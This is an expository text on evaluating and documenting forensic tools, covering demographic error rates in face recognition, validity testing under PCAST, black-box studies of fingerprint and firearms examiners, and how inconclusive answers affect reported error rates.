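| Environment | Evidentiary circumstance at the scene, implementation condition in the laboratory | Street lighting; contamination on a bench |
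| No explicit counterpart | Implementation condition (personnel) | An examiner's training |

The forensic distinction is useful because it separates what a laboratory can control from what it can't. A laboratory can restrict its claim to one model of analyser and buy that model, but it can't choose the shop's camera, so its tests have to cover the range of cameras it is likely to encounter. A card for a forensic tool needs to cover both the groups that one scheme omits and the staff that the other omits.

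### Factor lists for four tools

The table gives a starting list for each tool. Some of the entries under "groups" are kinds of sample rather than kinds of people.

| Tool | Groups | Instrumentation | Environment and material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | Age, sex, ethnic origin, skin tone; twins and siblings | Camera, lens, resolution, compression; size and make-up of the database | Lighting, head angle, expression, blur, covered or injured face; years between photographs |
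| DNA mixture software | Number of contributors; whether they are related; their ancestry | Testing kit, analyser, software version and settings | Total DNA, each person's share of it, degradation, contamination |
| Voice comparison | Sex, age, language, accent | Microphone, phone network, file compression | Length, noise, echo, speaking style, illness; time between recordings |
| Detectors of AI-generated text or media | Writer's first language and skill; genre; for media, the speaker's language or the subject's skin tone | Generator and its version; paraphrasing or editing software; file format | Length, mixture of human and AI work, cropping, screenshots, repeated uploads |

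**Face search.** Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of head angles, lighting, resolution and similar conditions within which the software should work. Outside it, bad images cause false matches as well as missed ones. In his example, a face image of 32 by 24 pixels scores as highly similar to a picture of somebody else, and turning the head to the side raises both error rates. *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026) reports that poor image-quality scores do not always predict matching failures in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency. A card should therefore give conditions that a user can measure, such as the width of the face in pixels, as well as any overall image-quality score.

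**DNA mixtures.** Relatives share many genetic variants, so software may find it harder to exclude a contributor's brother than a stranger. Ancestry matters because the calculation uses the frequency of each variant in a reference population. The number of contributors is awkward to classify, since it is a fact about the sample but the analyst often has to estimate it. Tests should include samples where that estimate is wrong. (A later section covers how laboratories validate such software.)

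In voice comparison, the difference between the two recordings can matter more than the quality of either. Police may have a noisy phone call from the offender and a clear interview with the suspect. A test that compares clear interviews with each other would be weak evidence of how well a system handles that case, so the model card should list recording conditions in pairs.

**AI detectors.** Each new model makes the list of generators out of date, so the card needs to name the generators tested and their versions. Workado's case suggests how much the type of text can matter. The FTC's 53% accuracy figure comes from general-purpose text, which is very different from the scholarly abstracts in the detector's training data. The FTC's announcement does not break the figure down by writer or language, so a teacher cannot tell from it how often the detector would flag the work of a student writing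 in a second language.

### Relevant factors that nobody tested

No developer can test everything in these lists, so a card's relevant factors will usually outnumber its evaluated ones. Sex was once a neglected factor in car crash tests. According to Mitchell and colleagues, the tests included dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers had found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. A reader could easily have assumed that the earlier results, though not false, applied to everyone.

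NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) explains a test of face search by sex and region of birth. It states openly that age also has an effect but that the test does not cover it. Readers then know to look elsewhere for results by age, which they can find in NIST's one-to-one tests.

A card should give the reason for leaving a factor out and, if known, the likely direction of its effect. A note such as "We had no recordings of people with colds, and expect more missed matches" is far more useful than no note. The claim also has to be limited to what was tested. If Workado had evidence for its figure, it could have kept the figure by restricting the claim to scholarly abstracts.

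### Who assigns the labels

Testing by group requires a group label for each person, either self-chosen or perceived by others. When both are available, the better choice depends on the question. A camera captures how someone looks, so perceived skin tone may predict a face tool's errors better than stated ethnicity. Self-identification is a better guide to who belongs to a community, so it is the better choice for testing whether a tool burdens that community. If neither kind of label is available, Mitchell and colleagues suggest using public figures with known identities. If annotators assign the labels, the documentation should include who they were, their instructions and pay, and how often they agreed.

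NIST has neither kind of ethnic label for its search test. It uses country of birth instead, and chooses countries with little recent migration from other continents, which rules out France, the UK and the US. It merges neighbouring countries, such as Nigeria and Ghana, to get larger samples, but does not merge whole continents because the people in them look too different. This is a sensible compromise for measuring whether an algorithm performs unequally on different groups of faces. It is less useful to a police force in London, because people born in West Africa are not the same group as Black British people. The records of sex are imperfect too, since about 0.2% of the people in NIST's database have photographs with conflicting entries, from either a typing error or a change in what the person reported.

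Collecting labels also puts privacy at risk. Ethnicity and health are sensitive, and results for a small enough group can identify its members. If a card reports one missed match among two women over 65 at a named workplace, colleagues may work out who she was. Mitchell and colleagues recommend consulting privacy and legal experts about which groups a developer may responsibly infer and how to store the information. They also mention differential privacy, which adds random noise to published figures so that readers cannot tell whether any one person's data contributed. The noise distorts figures for small groups most, because a change of two or three cases hardly affects a count of 3,000 but can swamp a count of ten. Collecting no labels avoids the privacy risk, but then nobody can find out whether the tool fails one group more than another.

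### How much groups differ in face recognition

NIST runs a continuing evaluation of face recognition algorithms that developers submit. *FRTE Demographics* describes the one-to-one test, in which an algorithm decides whether two photographs show the same person. To measure false matches, the testers pair high-quality portraits of different people who share a sex, an age band and a region of birth. Two sexes, five age bands and five regions make 50 groups. The testers set one threshold for each algorithm so that its overall false match rate is 3 in 100,000. A single threshold is realistic because a working system usually cannot adjust its threshold to the person in the picture.

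Grother gives results for an algorithm that the company Innovatrics submitted in March 2023. It falsely matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35, 1 in 200 pairs of Kenyan women aged 20 or under, and 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65. The last rate is about 220 times the first and about 460 times the overall rate, so a buyer who relied on the overall rate would have badly underestimated the risk of false matches among older Nigerian women.

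Newer algorithms still have the problem. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the leading algorithms had changed in NIST's latest results but the disparities remained. The disparities vary greatly between products, and Grother notes that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces. That fits NIST's explanation that false matches can rise for groups with too few faces in the training data.

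NIST attributes missed matches, by contrast, largely to photography problems, such as poor lighting of dark skin, overexposure of fair skin, or a camera not adjusted for a very tall or short person. A better camera may fix these errors, but it won't fix false matches, which occur even with excellent pictures. In NIST's large 2019 study of demographic effects, groups differed much more in false matches than in missed ones. A card that reported only missed matches could therefore make a tool look fair even if its false matches differed greatly between groups.

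Searching a database adds a complication. Grother gives an approximation for the chance that a search for someone who isn't in the database returns a false match:

$$FPIR \approx N \times FMR$$

The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is approximately *N* × FMR, where *N* is the number of people in the database and FMR is the false match rate for a single comparison. The approximation holds when the result is well below one, though some algorithms do not follow it. In Grother's example, a database holds 20,000 people from one group, with an FMR of 1 in 100,000, and 80,000 from another, with an FMR of 1 in 10 million. The example assumes no false matches between groups. Searches for people from the first group then produce false positives 20% of the time, and searches for people from the second 0.8% of the time. The FMRs differ by a factor of 100, but the FPIRs differ by a factor of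 only 25, because the first group has a quarter as many people in the database.

NIST's search test uses a database of about 350,000 people in eight groups (two sexes from four regions) and more than 850,000 search photographs. In one published example, the false positive rate for East Asian women is about 200 times that for Eastern European women. In another, the rate for West African women is about 19 times that for Eastern European women, and in a third, no group's rate is more than three times theirs.

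These differences partly reflect who is in the database, which contains 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. If false matches occur only within a group and Grother's formula holds, the larger number of East Asian women explains a factor of about 3.4, which leaves a roughly 60-fold difference per comparison. West African women had fewer potential lookalikes, so the same adjustment raises their 19-fold difference to about 50-fold, much closer to the East Asian figure. NIST warns that its search figures do not carry over to other databases. The claim for a search tool therefore has to describe both the people the police will search for and the people in the database.

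### Seventy-two cells

Grother's results also show why reporting error rates by one factor at a time is not enough. In searches with a 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI, men were generally easier to recognize than women, but among teenagers the order reversed. In searches made ten years after the first photograph, the software missed 15.5% of the women and 22.3% of the men who had been enrolled in their early teens. Reporting a single rate for each sex across all ages would have hidden this reversal.

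The difficulty is the number of combinations. Three ethnic groups, two sexes, four age bands and three levels of image quality make

$$3 \times 2 \times 4 \times 3 = 72 \text{ cells}$$

A test with 720 people, spread evenly across 72 cells, has only ten people in each cell. If each person supplies one trial, a single error changes the cell's error rate by ten percentage points. Even a cell with no errors is weak evidence of accuracy, since a tool with a true error rate of 26% would make no errors in ten trials about 5% of the time. Ruling out an error rate above 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 error-free trials per cell, or 21,600 in total.

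Small cells also produce false alarms. Suppose the true error rate is 5% in every cell. With ten trials each, about 43 of the 72 cells will show no errors, and about six will show an error rate of 20% or more. A developer who picked out the worst cell afterwards might spend months fixing a problem that didn't exist, and one who wanted a flattering result could report only cells with no errors.

Image quality can vary between photos of the same person, so testers can photograph everyone at all three levels. The 720 people then fall into only 24 groups of 30, and each group supplies 30 trials at each quality level. Because the same faces recur, those trials are not fully independent, but the comparison between quality levels becomes more precise. Testers can also recruit more people for the cells that matter most instead of filling every cell equally.

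Those cells should be chosen before the test, on the following grounds:

- earlier results or a known mechanism suggest that the tool will do badly there, as with older West African women in face matching;
- an error would do unusual harm, or the people in the cell will meet the tool unusually often;
- the cell resembles the cases in which someone will rely on the result.

For the last of these, Swofford and colleagues suggest sorting test results into three groups, by whether the conditions were easier than, similar to or harder than those of the case. Merging cells is reasonable when the same mechanism should affect all of them, but not when the only purpose is to reach a respectable sample size, because a merged cell can hide a bad result just as an overall average can.

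The card should give the number of trials behind each figure and list the cells that were too small to report. In a 2026 iris recognition test by NIST, about 68.5% of the test data came from white men and 1.9% from Black women, and the analysis left out other races because they appeared too rarely. (NIST prints these shares as "0.685%" and "0.019%", but the four shares it lists add up to 1, which suggests they are proportions rather than percentages.) Because NIST states the omission, readers have no reason to assume that the missing groups had no errors.

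## Building the test

A developer who has decided which groups and conditions to report still has to find test cases. The results depend heavily on where those cases come from and who controls the test.

### How the true answer is known

Casework makes poor test material because in most cases nobody ever learns the true answer. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), describes the testimony of a former head of the FBI's fingerprint unit. He put the bureau's error rate at one in 11 million because it had made 11 million identifications in 11 years and knew of one mistake, but that rate is right only if every mistake had come to light.

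Sometimes a more reliable method later supplies the correct answers for test cases. In 2002 the FBI ran DNA tests on hairs that its examiners had matched under a microscope, and 11% of the matched pairs were from different people. That figure is a false discovery rate, so it doesn't apply to a laboratory with a different base rate of true matches.

The usual solution is to make items with a known origin, by taking prints from known fingers, firing bullets from known guns or mixing DNA from known donors. People can still mislabel these items. In an FBI fingerprint study discussed below, a file-naming error turned an intended same-source pair into a different-source one, as To and Cuellar (2026) note in *Forensic Fingerprint Examiner Performance, from Hicklin et al. 2025*. The researchers found the error and adjusted their counts. When examiners rarely make mistakes, an undetected labelling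 error can seriously distort the measured error rate. If 1 in 500 pairs labelled "different source" share a source, a perfect examiner will appear to have a false positive rate of 0.2%.

### Keeping the test independent

Test items should be new to the tool, and checking for duplicate files is not enough to ensure this. Suppose a developer puts half of each person's photographs in the training set and half in the test set. The sets share no photographs but contain the same people, so the test measures only how well the tool recognizes people it was trained on. The developer should instead put all of each person's photographs in one set or the other.

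Items can also be too similar to each other. In an addendum to its report, PCAST (2017) points out that some tests of DNA software on four- and five-person mixtures used only a few sets of donors, and in some cases only one. A hundred mixtures from the same five people all have the same overlaps between their genetic profiles, and those overlaps are much of what makes mixtures difficult.

The developer has to fix the threshold before the test. Otherwise, a developer with 100 different-source pairs could look at the scores, set the threshold just above the highest one and report no false matches, however bad the tool was. That threshold would produce false matches on about 1% of new different-source pairs, on average. PCAST applies the rule to the whole plan of analysis, as drug regulators do with clinical trials. A test set also becomes less reliable with reuse, because a developer who adjusts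 the tool after each round of results is in effect training it on the test.

PCAST also wants people with no stake in the result to conduct or oversee the test. It again cites drug trials, which the manufacturer pays for but independent doctors often run. Its other requirements include open data and similar results from separate research groups.

### An ordinary test set and a hard one

Mitchell and colleagues' advice to use two test sets makes sense because the sets serve different purposes. A set that resembles normal use gives an estimate of how often users will encounter an error. A set of hard cases shows where the tool fails, but its error rate doesn't predict the rate in normal use, because the tester decided how many hard cases to include. Pooling the two sets gives an error rate that neither estimates how often users will encounter errors nor shows where the tool fails.

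*Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports a deliberately hard test in which 173 examiners made 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases. The researchers chose guns that don't leave certain helpful marks, used steel ammunition, and included pairs of items fired up to 850 shots apart. The false positive rate was 0.656% for bullets and 0.93% for cartridge cases. The rate in ordinary casework may well be lower, but a hard test can't measure the difference.

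Synthetic data can fill gaps in either set when real examples of a group or condition are scarce. It also lets the tester change one thing and hold everything else constant, as the toxicity card's sentence templates did. However, it cannot show whether real cases behave like the made-up ones.

Two competing DNA programs reached different conclusions in a New York murder case about whether a sample contained a trace of the defendant's DNA, around 1% of the total. PCAST met the developers of both programs. One of them, Mark Perlin, argued that his program needed no empirical testing because its mathematics could not wrongly implicate anyone. PCAST replied that the mathematics relies on assumptions about real samples, such as how often a genetic variant fails to show up. Simulated samples built on the same assumptions would not expose a mistake in those assumptions, so a card should report results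 on synthetic data separately from results on real cases.

### Black-box studies

Researchers can test a method step by step if its steps are precisely defined, which they are not when an examiner decides by eye that two fingerprints match. For such judgments, PCAST recommends a black-box study, in which many examiners are scored on their answers alone. The same design suits software whose workings the developer keeps secret.

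Each test item should be a single, independent comparison. Examiners in many older firearms studies received a set of bullets and a set of guns that always included the right gun for every bullet. An examiner who is sure of nine bullets out of ten can match the last by elimination. According to PCAST, studies with this "closed-set" design have underestimated the rates of false positives and inconclusive answers by more than a hundredfold. An OSAC subcommittee defended such designs, arguing that examiners often begin real cases by sorting ammunition. PCAST replied that sorting is a different skill from determining whether a bullet came from a particular gun, which is what examiners testify about in court.

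### Foundational validity and validity as applied

PCAST distinguishes two kinds of validity. A method has *foundational validity* if empirical studies show that it is repeatable (the same examiner gets the same result again), reproducible (other examiners get it too) and accurate, at measured levels that suit the intended use. *Validity as applied* concerns the particular case. The examiner must have shown in tests that they can use the method reliably, must have done so in this case, and must not claim more than the studies support.

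A method can have foundational validity without validity as applied, but not the reverse. Fingerprint comparison may work well in general while one badly trained examiner gets it wrong. PCAST insists that experience, certification and professional agreement cannot substitute for testing.

By this standard, PCAST found good evidence for fingerprint comparison and for DNA from one person or a simple mixture of two. For complex DNA mixtures, the evidence covered only samples with up to three contributors, where at least 20% of the DNA came from the person of interest. Firearms comparison had only one properly designed study at the time, and PCAST wanted at least two. PCAST found no properly designed studies for bitemark, shoeprint or microscopic hair comparison.

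### The replies to PCAST

The Justice Department responded on the day of publication that PCAST had overlooked numerous suitable studies. PCAST then asked for these studies, and 26 parties responded, citing more than 400 papers, most of which PCAST had already reviewed. In December the department told PCAST that it had no further studies to offer. By then, Attorney General Loretta Lynch had announced that the department would not adopt the recommendations on what courts should admit, as The Intercept's *FBI and DOJ Vow to Continue Using Junk Science* (2016) reports.

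OSAC's fingerprint subcommittee had a more practical objection. It agreed that black-box studies were necessary but feared that they would use up the money for research into how examiners reach decisions, which could eventually replace judgment with measurement. PCAST accepted this argument for fingerprints, where good black-box studies already existed. In other disciplines, it argued, practitioners should either test their subjective methods or stop basing testimony on them.

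In January 2021 the Justice Department published a longer rebuttal. According to Forensic Resources, the department's first argument is that examiners compare features visually and state conclusions in words, so their work is not measurement and the rules of measurement science do not apply. This defence is weak because an examiner who says "same source" about prints from two people is wrong, and researchers can count such errors whether or not anyone took a measurement.

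The department also objected, with better reason, to requiring that a study meet every one of PCAST's design criteria. A careful study with confidential data is still evidence, and PCAST itself praised the FBI's first fingerprint study as an "excellent example", although the FBI has an obvious interest in how well fingerprint examiners perform. Democracy Forward (2021) filed the Union of Concerned Scientists' formal request that the department retract the statement.

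### The FBI's second fingerprint study

The FBI's first study, published in 2011, had 169 examiners and 744 pairs of prints. According to the National Institute of Justice's *History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study*, its false positive rate was 0.1%. The *Miami-Dade Research Study for the Reliability of the ACE-V Process*, with 109 examiners, found a rate of 3.0%. This thirtyfold difference between two studies of the same skill is a good reason to require more than one study, as PCAST does.

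*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (Hicklin, Richetelli et al., 2025) reports on a successor study that the FBI Laboratory ran with a contractor, Noblis. A latent print is a mark left on an object, and examiners often compare it with candidates from a database search. The FBI's *Latent Print Examiner Black Box 2022 Study*, a draft of the participants' instructions, explains why these searches are a concern. The database had grown from about 58 million people in 2009 to 128 million in 2021, and the search software had improved. If the person who left a print is not in the database, a better search of 1.28 billion fingers will find a closer lookalike.

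The researchers therefore used the FBI's system to find very similar prints from other people. These pairs are hard, but they are also largely representative of what an examiner sees after a search. The latent prints came from 150 fingers belonging to 23 people. Each finger was meant to supply one same-source and one different-source pair, but the naming error changed the totals to 149 same-source and 151 different-source pairs.

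The participants were 156 examiners who had recently done casework for US government agencies. Each received 20 same-source pairs and 80 different-source pairs without being told the proportion. A website showed them one pair at a time, with the finger's position and the surface the latent print came from. They could not skip a pair, change the order or revise a submitted answer. They first judged whether the prints were good enough to compare and, if so, chose between identification, exclusion and inconclusive.

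| Answer | Same-source pairs (2,830 responses) | Different-source pairs (11,394 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | 62.6% | 0.2% (wrong) |
| Exclusion | 4.2% (wrong) | 69.8% |
| Inconclusive | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| No value for comparison | 15.8% | 17.2% |

All of these are shares of every response, and the error rates rise if researchers leave out the last two rows.

The 0.2% amounts to about 23 false identifications, and one participant made most of them. That person must have wrongly identified more than a tenth of the different-source pairs they saw. The rate for everyone else would be roughly 0.1% or less. No two examiners made the same false identification, even though each different-source pair received about 75 responses on average. This suggests that a second examiner would catch most such errors if they did not know the first one's answer. They would catch a smaller share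 of wrong exclusions, 15% of which other examiners repeated.

Hicklin and colleagues found no evidence that the larger database had increased false identifications. They suggest that precautions at some agencies may be working.

### Volunteers and missing answers

The statisticians Kori Khan and Alicia Carriquiry, in *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (2022), argue that such studies can grossly underestimate error rates. Their first objection is that examiners choose whether to take part, and those who doubt their own ability may be less willing to spend a working day or more being tested. In its application for permission to run the second study, *Supporting Statement for Paperwork Reduction Act Submissions*, the FBI planned for about 250 participants and offered them no payment, although their employers could pay them. The study ended up with 156.

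People also drop out. In *Measuring factors associated with identification thresholds in fingerprint analysts*, the researchers recruited 77 examiners and collected data from 56.

Missing answers distort a measured error rate most when the examiners who skip questions also make more mistakes. Khan and Carriquiry found this pattern in data from two black-box studies. In a hypothetical study, 100 examiners each receive 100 different-source pairs. Ninety of them have a false positive rate of 0.5% and answer everything, and the other ten have a rate of 8% and answer half. The expected result is 85 errors in 9,500 answers, a rate of 0.89%. If everyone had answered everything, the expected rate would have been 1.25%.

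The second FBI study didn't let participants skip difficult pairs, but they could still quit. The 156 examiners should have produced 15,600 responses but produced 14,224, so about 9% were missing. Around 1,090 of the missing responses were for different-source pairs. If examiners had made false identifications on only 2% of those, the overall false identification rate would have been nearly 0.4% instead of 0.2%. *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies* proposes modeling such gaps statistically, but any model has to make assumptions about the missing responses.

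The items raise a similar problem, because the prints came from only twenty-three people and the researchers chose which ones to use. Defenders of black-box studies can answer that the items are often harder than casework and that participants work without a colleague to check their conclusions, as in the firearms study above. Both points suggest the studies might overstate the errors that reach a court. Nobody has measured whether any overstatement offsets the effect of the missing examiners and answers, so it is safest to treat the 0.2% as the rate for examiners who volunteered, on pairs like these.

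The FBI's appeal for volunteers, *Latent Print Examiner Black Box Study 2022* (2023), also listed as a benefit to society that the study would "ensure the continued admissibility of fingerprint evidence in court". That is an awkward aim for a study that might have found a high error rate. But the researchers published their data with the article, so critics can repeat the analysis.

Blind testing inside a laboratory avoids relying on volunteers. CSAFE, a forensic statistics centre at Iowa State University, describes one laboratory's programme, in which a quality control team gives examiners test prints as if they were ordinary work. Every examiner takes part, and the test covers the database search as well as the comparison. The true source appeared among the top ten search results only 41.7% of the time, although researchers had expected 53.4% based on the quality of the prints (CSAFE, 2025).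 Studies that use ready-made pairs cannot detect such search failures. The test prints may have been unusually good, though, because only 1.6% were judged to have no value for comparison, while the FBI's volunteers gave that answer for about one pair in six.

### When a laboratory needs its own test

Few laboratories have the resources for a study with 156 examiners, so most have to rely partly on other people's data. Swofford and colleagues suggest checking whether those data predict a laboratory's own results by having several laboratories examine the same or similar samples and compare their answers.

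Software with fixed logic is easy to check, because the same input always gives the same output. A laboratory can run some of the developer's test items through its own copy, and the scores should match the developer's exactly. If they don't, the version or the settings probably differ. This checks the installation, but it doesn't show how the program will handle images from the laboratory's own cameras.

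Results from a shared study carry over less well when the method depends on judgment. One examiner made most of the false identifications behind the FBI's average, so that average may not describe a given laboratory's examiners, and each has to be tested individually. A laboratory also needs its own data if it changes the threshold or the procedure, uses different equipment, or receives evidence in worse condition than anything in the shared study. In the New York case, the judge excluded the DNA software's result because there had been too little validity testing.

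An in-house test is usually too small to replace the larger study. It can reveal a serious problem, but testing 50 different-source pairs without a mistake cannot rule out a false positive rate of nearly 6%, let alone confirm one of 0.2%.

### What a card should say about its test data

At a minimum, the evaluation data section of a card should give:

- where the items came from, how many there were, and how many separate people or objects supplied them;
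- how the tester knew the true answers and checked the labels;
- whether any person or object also appears in the training data, or a plain admission that the developer doesn't know;
- which results come from ordinary items, which from hard ones and which from synthetic ones;
- the version tested, and whether the tester fixed the threshold and the plan of analysis before seeing any results;
- who ran the test, who paid for it and what they stood to gain;
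- for human examiners, how many started, how many finished, how many answers are missing, and whether they knew it was a test;
- which results come from the developer and which from the laboratory that uses the tool;
- where an outsider can get the result for each item.

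## Measuring tools that report a category

For a tool that reports only "match" or "no match", the two error rates are the fraction of different-source pairs it reports as matches and the fraction of same-source pairs it reports as non-matches. Many forensic methods also allow the answer "inconclusive". Since 2019 researchers have argued about how to count those answers, a choice that can change a published error rate a hundredfold.

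### Why two rates stop being enough

If a yes/no tool wrongly reports a match on 1% of different-source pairs, it correctly reports no match on the other 99%. The false positive rate therefore describes all the different-source results, and the false negative rate describes all the same-source results. A reader can rebuild the whole confusion matrix, as percentages, from these two rates.

When examiners can also answer "inconclusive", the rate of wrong identifications no longer determines the rate of correct exclusions. If examiners wrongly identified 1% of different-source pairs, the other 99% could be nearly all exclusions or nearly all inconclusives. The reader therefore needs four rates, two for same-source pairs and two for different-source pairs. Swofford and colleagues state in a 2025 NIST report that, as a general rule, each category added to a yes/no scale requires two more rates.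 American firearms examiners have a five-category scale with three grades of inconclusive, so a full description of their performance requires eight rates.

Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024) compare two extreme methods in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*. One answers "inconclusive" every time and the other gets every comparison right, yet both have false positive and false negative rates of zero. The paper also compares two more realistic methods, here called A and B.

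| | Identification | Inconclusive | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, same source | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| Method A, different source | 1% | 40% | 59% |
| Method B, same source | 59% | 40% | 1% |
| Method B, different source | 1% | 10% | 89% |

Methods A and B both have error rates of 1%. Method A gives an inconclusive result four times as often when the sources differ as when they are the same, and method B does the opposite. A juror who hears "inconclusive" should therefore lean towards different sources with method A and the same source with method B, but the error rates don't show this difference.

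*How to make better forensic decisions* explains that an examiner who can answer "inconclusive" has two thresholds instead of one. The examiner reports an identification above the upper threshold, an exclusion below the lower one, and no decision in between. Moving the thresholds apart reduces both kinds of error, even if the examiner is no better at distinguishing sources.

### One set of answers, three error rates

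Suppose examiners make 3,000 different-source comparisons. They wrongly identify 20, exclude 980 and call 2,000 inconclusive.

| Treatment of inconclusives | Calculation | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Included in the total but not counted as errors | 20 / 3,000 | 0.67% |
| Left out altogether | 20 / 1,000 | 2.0% |
| Counted as errors | 2,020 / 3,000 | 67% |

Most firearms studies use the method that gives 0.67%. Its defenders argue that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" makes no claim about where an item came from, so the answer can't be false. Crime-scene bullets are often too damaged to support any conclusion, and an examiner who recognizes this has done the job properly. Critics object that inconclusives then add to the denominator of the error rate but never to the numerator. Cuellar, Vanderplas and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological Problems in Every Black-Box Study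 of Forensic Firearm Comparisons*, note that participants can therefore avoid the hardest items without raising the study's error rate.

PCAST preferred to leave inconclusives out, which gives an error rate of 2.0%. This rate is useful to someone who has been told of a definite conclusion and wants to know how often definite conclusions about different-source items are wrong. But an examiner can still lower it by calling an item inconclusive when they would have got it wrong. The FDA's guidance on diagnostic tests, which Cuellar and colleagues take as their model, calls it "inappropriate" to discard equivocal results.

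In Undark's *Rifling Through the Evidence* (2026), Maria Cuellar, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, compares an inconclusive to a student's exam answer. A student who wrote "inconclusive", she says, would obviously not know the answer. Counting every inconclusive as a wrong answer gives an error rate of 67%. That would be an absurd estimate of how often examiners make false accusations, since it treats 2,000 refusals to answer like 2,000 false identifications. Cuellar and colleagues use it as one end of a range. Following the FDA, they count every inconclusive first as an identification and then as an exclusion, and report both results.

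The psychologists Itiel Dror and Nicholas Scurich proposed, as a compromise, counting an inconclusive response as an error only if the item contained enough information for a definite answer. A panel of experts, or the majority of participants, would decide whether it did. But in a study of palm prints, 45 identifications contradicted a majority who had excluded the same pair, and the majority was wrong in 36 of those cases.

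### The FBI/Ames firearms study

The example's numbers are close to those from a real study, the hard firearms test of 173 examiners described earlier. Ames Laboratory, a US Department of Energy lab, ran it for the FBI. *A call for open science in forensics* describes it as the largest study so far of firearms examiners' performance.

The researchers mailed packets of 15 bullet sets and 15 cartridge-case sets to volunteer examiners, none of whom worked for the FBI. Each set contained one questioned item and two items fired from a single known gun, all from the same make and model. About a third of the sets were true matches, but the share varied between packets so that examiners could not work out the answers by elimination.

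For bullets from different guns, the examiners made 20 false identifications, 1,861 inconclusives and 961 eliminations (their word for exclusions). The false positive rate is 0.70% if inconclusives count as correct, 2.0% if they are left out, and 66% if they count as false positives. For cartridge cases, the corresponding rates are 0.92%, 1.9% and about 51%.

The full results for bullets are more informative than any of these rates. The last column divides the larger percentage by the smaller, which gives a likelihood ratio for each answer.

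| Answer | Same gun (1,405 sets) | Different guns (2,842 sets) | What the answer favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | 76.6% | 0.7% | Same gun, about 109 times |
| Inconclusive A: some agreement in fine marks | 9.0% | 9.4% | Neither |
| Inconclusive B: no clear agreement or disagreement | 8.9% | 29.8% | Different guns, about 3 times |
| Inconclusive C: some disagreement | 2.6% | 26.2% | Different guns, about 10 times |
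| Elimination | 2.9% | 33.8% | Different guns, about 12 times |

In this test, an "inconclusive C" was almost as good a sign of different guns as an elimination. A laboratory that reports all three inconclusive grades as "inconclusive" loses that information, which usually disadvantages a suspect whose gun did not fire the bullet. When the gun had not fired the bullet, examiners eliminated it in only a third of comparisons.

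Keith Monson and two FBI colleagues, who report these results in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, do not count inconclusives as errors. They argue that adding them to false identifications would mix an important measure with one that reflects no fault by the examiner. They give three reasons why inconclusives were so much more common when the guns differed: the guns were chosen to leave similar marks, the examiners could not fire the guns themselves, and 7% of examiners worked under policies against eliminating a gun on fine marks alone.

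Those policies can account for only a small part of the 65% rate. Poor marks don't fully explain it either, because the same guns and ammunition supplied both kinds of set, and only 20% of the same-gun sets were inconclusive. Habit may account for some of the difference. *Treatment of inconclusives in the AFTE range of conclusions*, a review of earlier firearms studies, found that inconclusive rates differed greatly between regions with different training and reporting norms. In some regions, examiners were also notably more likely to call different-source items inconclusive than same-source ones.

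### Performance and conformance

Swofford and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that the dispute mixes up two properties, which they call method performance and method conformance.

*Method performance* is how well a method's answers separate same-source pairs from different-source pairs. They want laboratories to report it as a full table, with one row for same-source pairs, one for different-source pairs, and a column for each possible answer. An inconclusive answer then counts as neither correct nor incorrect. Guyll and colleagues (2023), in *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, also favour reporting every type of answer, with a likelihood ratio for each. Readers can calculate any of the three error rates from the table, which also contains information that an error rate leaves out.

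*Method conformance* is whether the analyst followed the procedure that the laboratory had tested. For example, a procedure might require an identification when two fingerprints share at least 12 clear features and forbid one otherwise. An examiner who finds nine features and answers "inconclusive" has followed it. Declaring a match on nine would violate it even if the prints do match, because the laboratory has no test results for identifications made on nine features. An "inconclusive" can also be inappropriate by this standard, as when the examiner finds 14 features and the procedure therefore requires an identification.

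Swofford and colleagues also want a table showing how often different analysts give the same answer to the same item. If analysts often disagree, pooled results are a poor guide to any one analyst. The same examiner can also give different answers to the same item. In a later phase of the FBI/Ames study, 105 examiners unknowingly received some of their earlier sets again. *Repeatability and reproducibility of comparison decisions by firearms examiners* reports that they repeated their answer on the five-category scale for 78.3% of true matches and 64.5% of true non-matches.

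This is the best available proposal, and NIST reports that the Texas Forensic Science Commission supports it, but it is hard to apply to firearms. Checking conformance requires a written procedure with criteria that another person can verify, while a firearms examiner decides by eye whether two sets of marks agree sufficiently. Swofford and colleagues accept that a laboratory without detailed procedures and decision criteria is unlikely to be able to show that its results come from a reliable method.

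### Newer results on firearms

*Accuracy and Reproducibility of Bullet Comparison Decisions by Forensic Examiners* (Hicklin, Parks and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer study by NIST and the contractor Noblis. Forty-nine examiners made 3,156 comparisons, which for the first time included damaged bullets and pairs of different ammunition types. Nearly all the wrong exclusions occurred when examiners compared two types of ammunition fired from the same gun.

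Error rates varied so much with the gun, the ammunition and the examiner that the researchers advise against quoting any overall rate. The Bullet Black Box Working Group, a panel of mainly firearms examiners, agreed in *Implications of the Bullet Black Box Study* (2025). It also wants anyone who quotes a rate to state whether the denominator is every item presented, every item the examiner thought fit to compare, or only definite answers.

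Two of the working group's observations are relevant to the dispute over inconclusives. Eighteen of the 49 examiners never excluded a bullet fired from the same model of gun, although their employers allowed it. Most examiners who made no errors also gave fewer correct answers and more inconclusives than average, so ranking by error rate alone would put these cautious examiners at the top.

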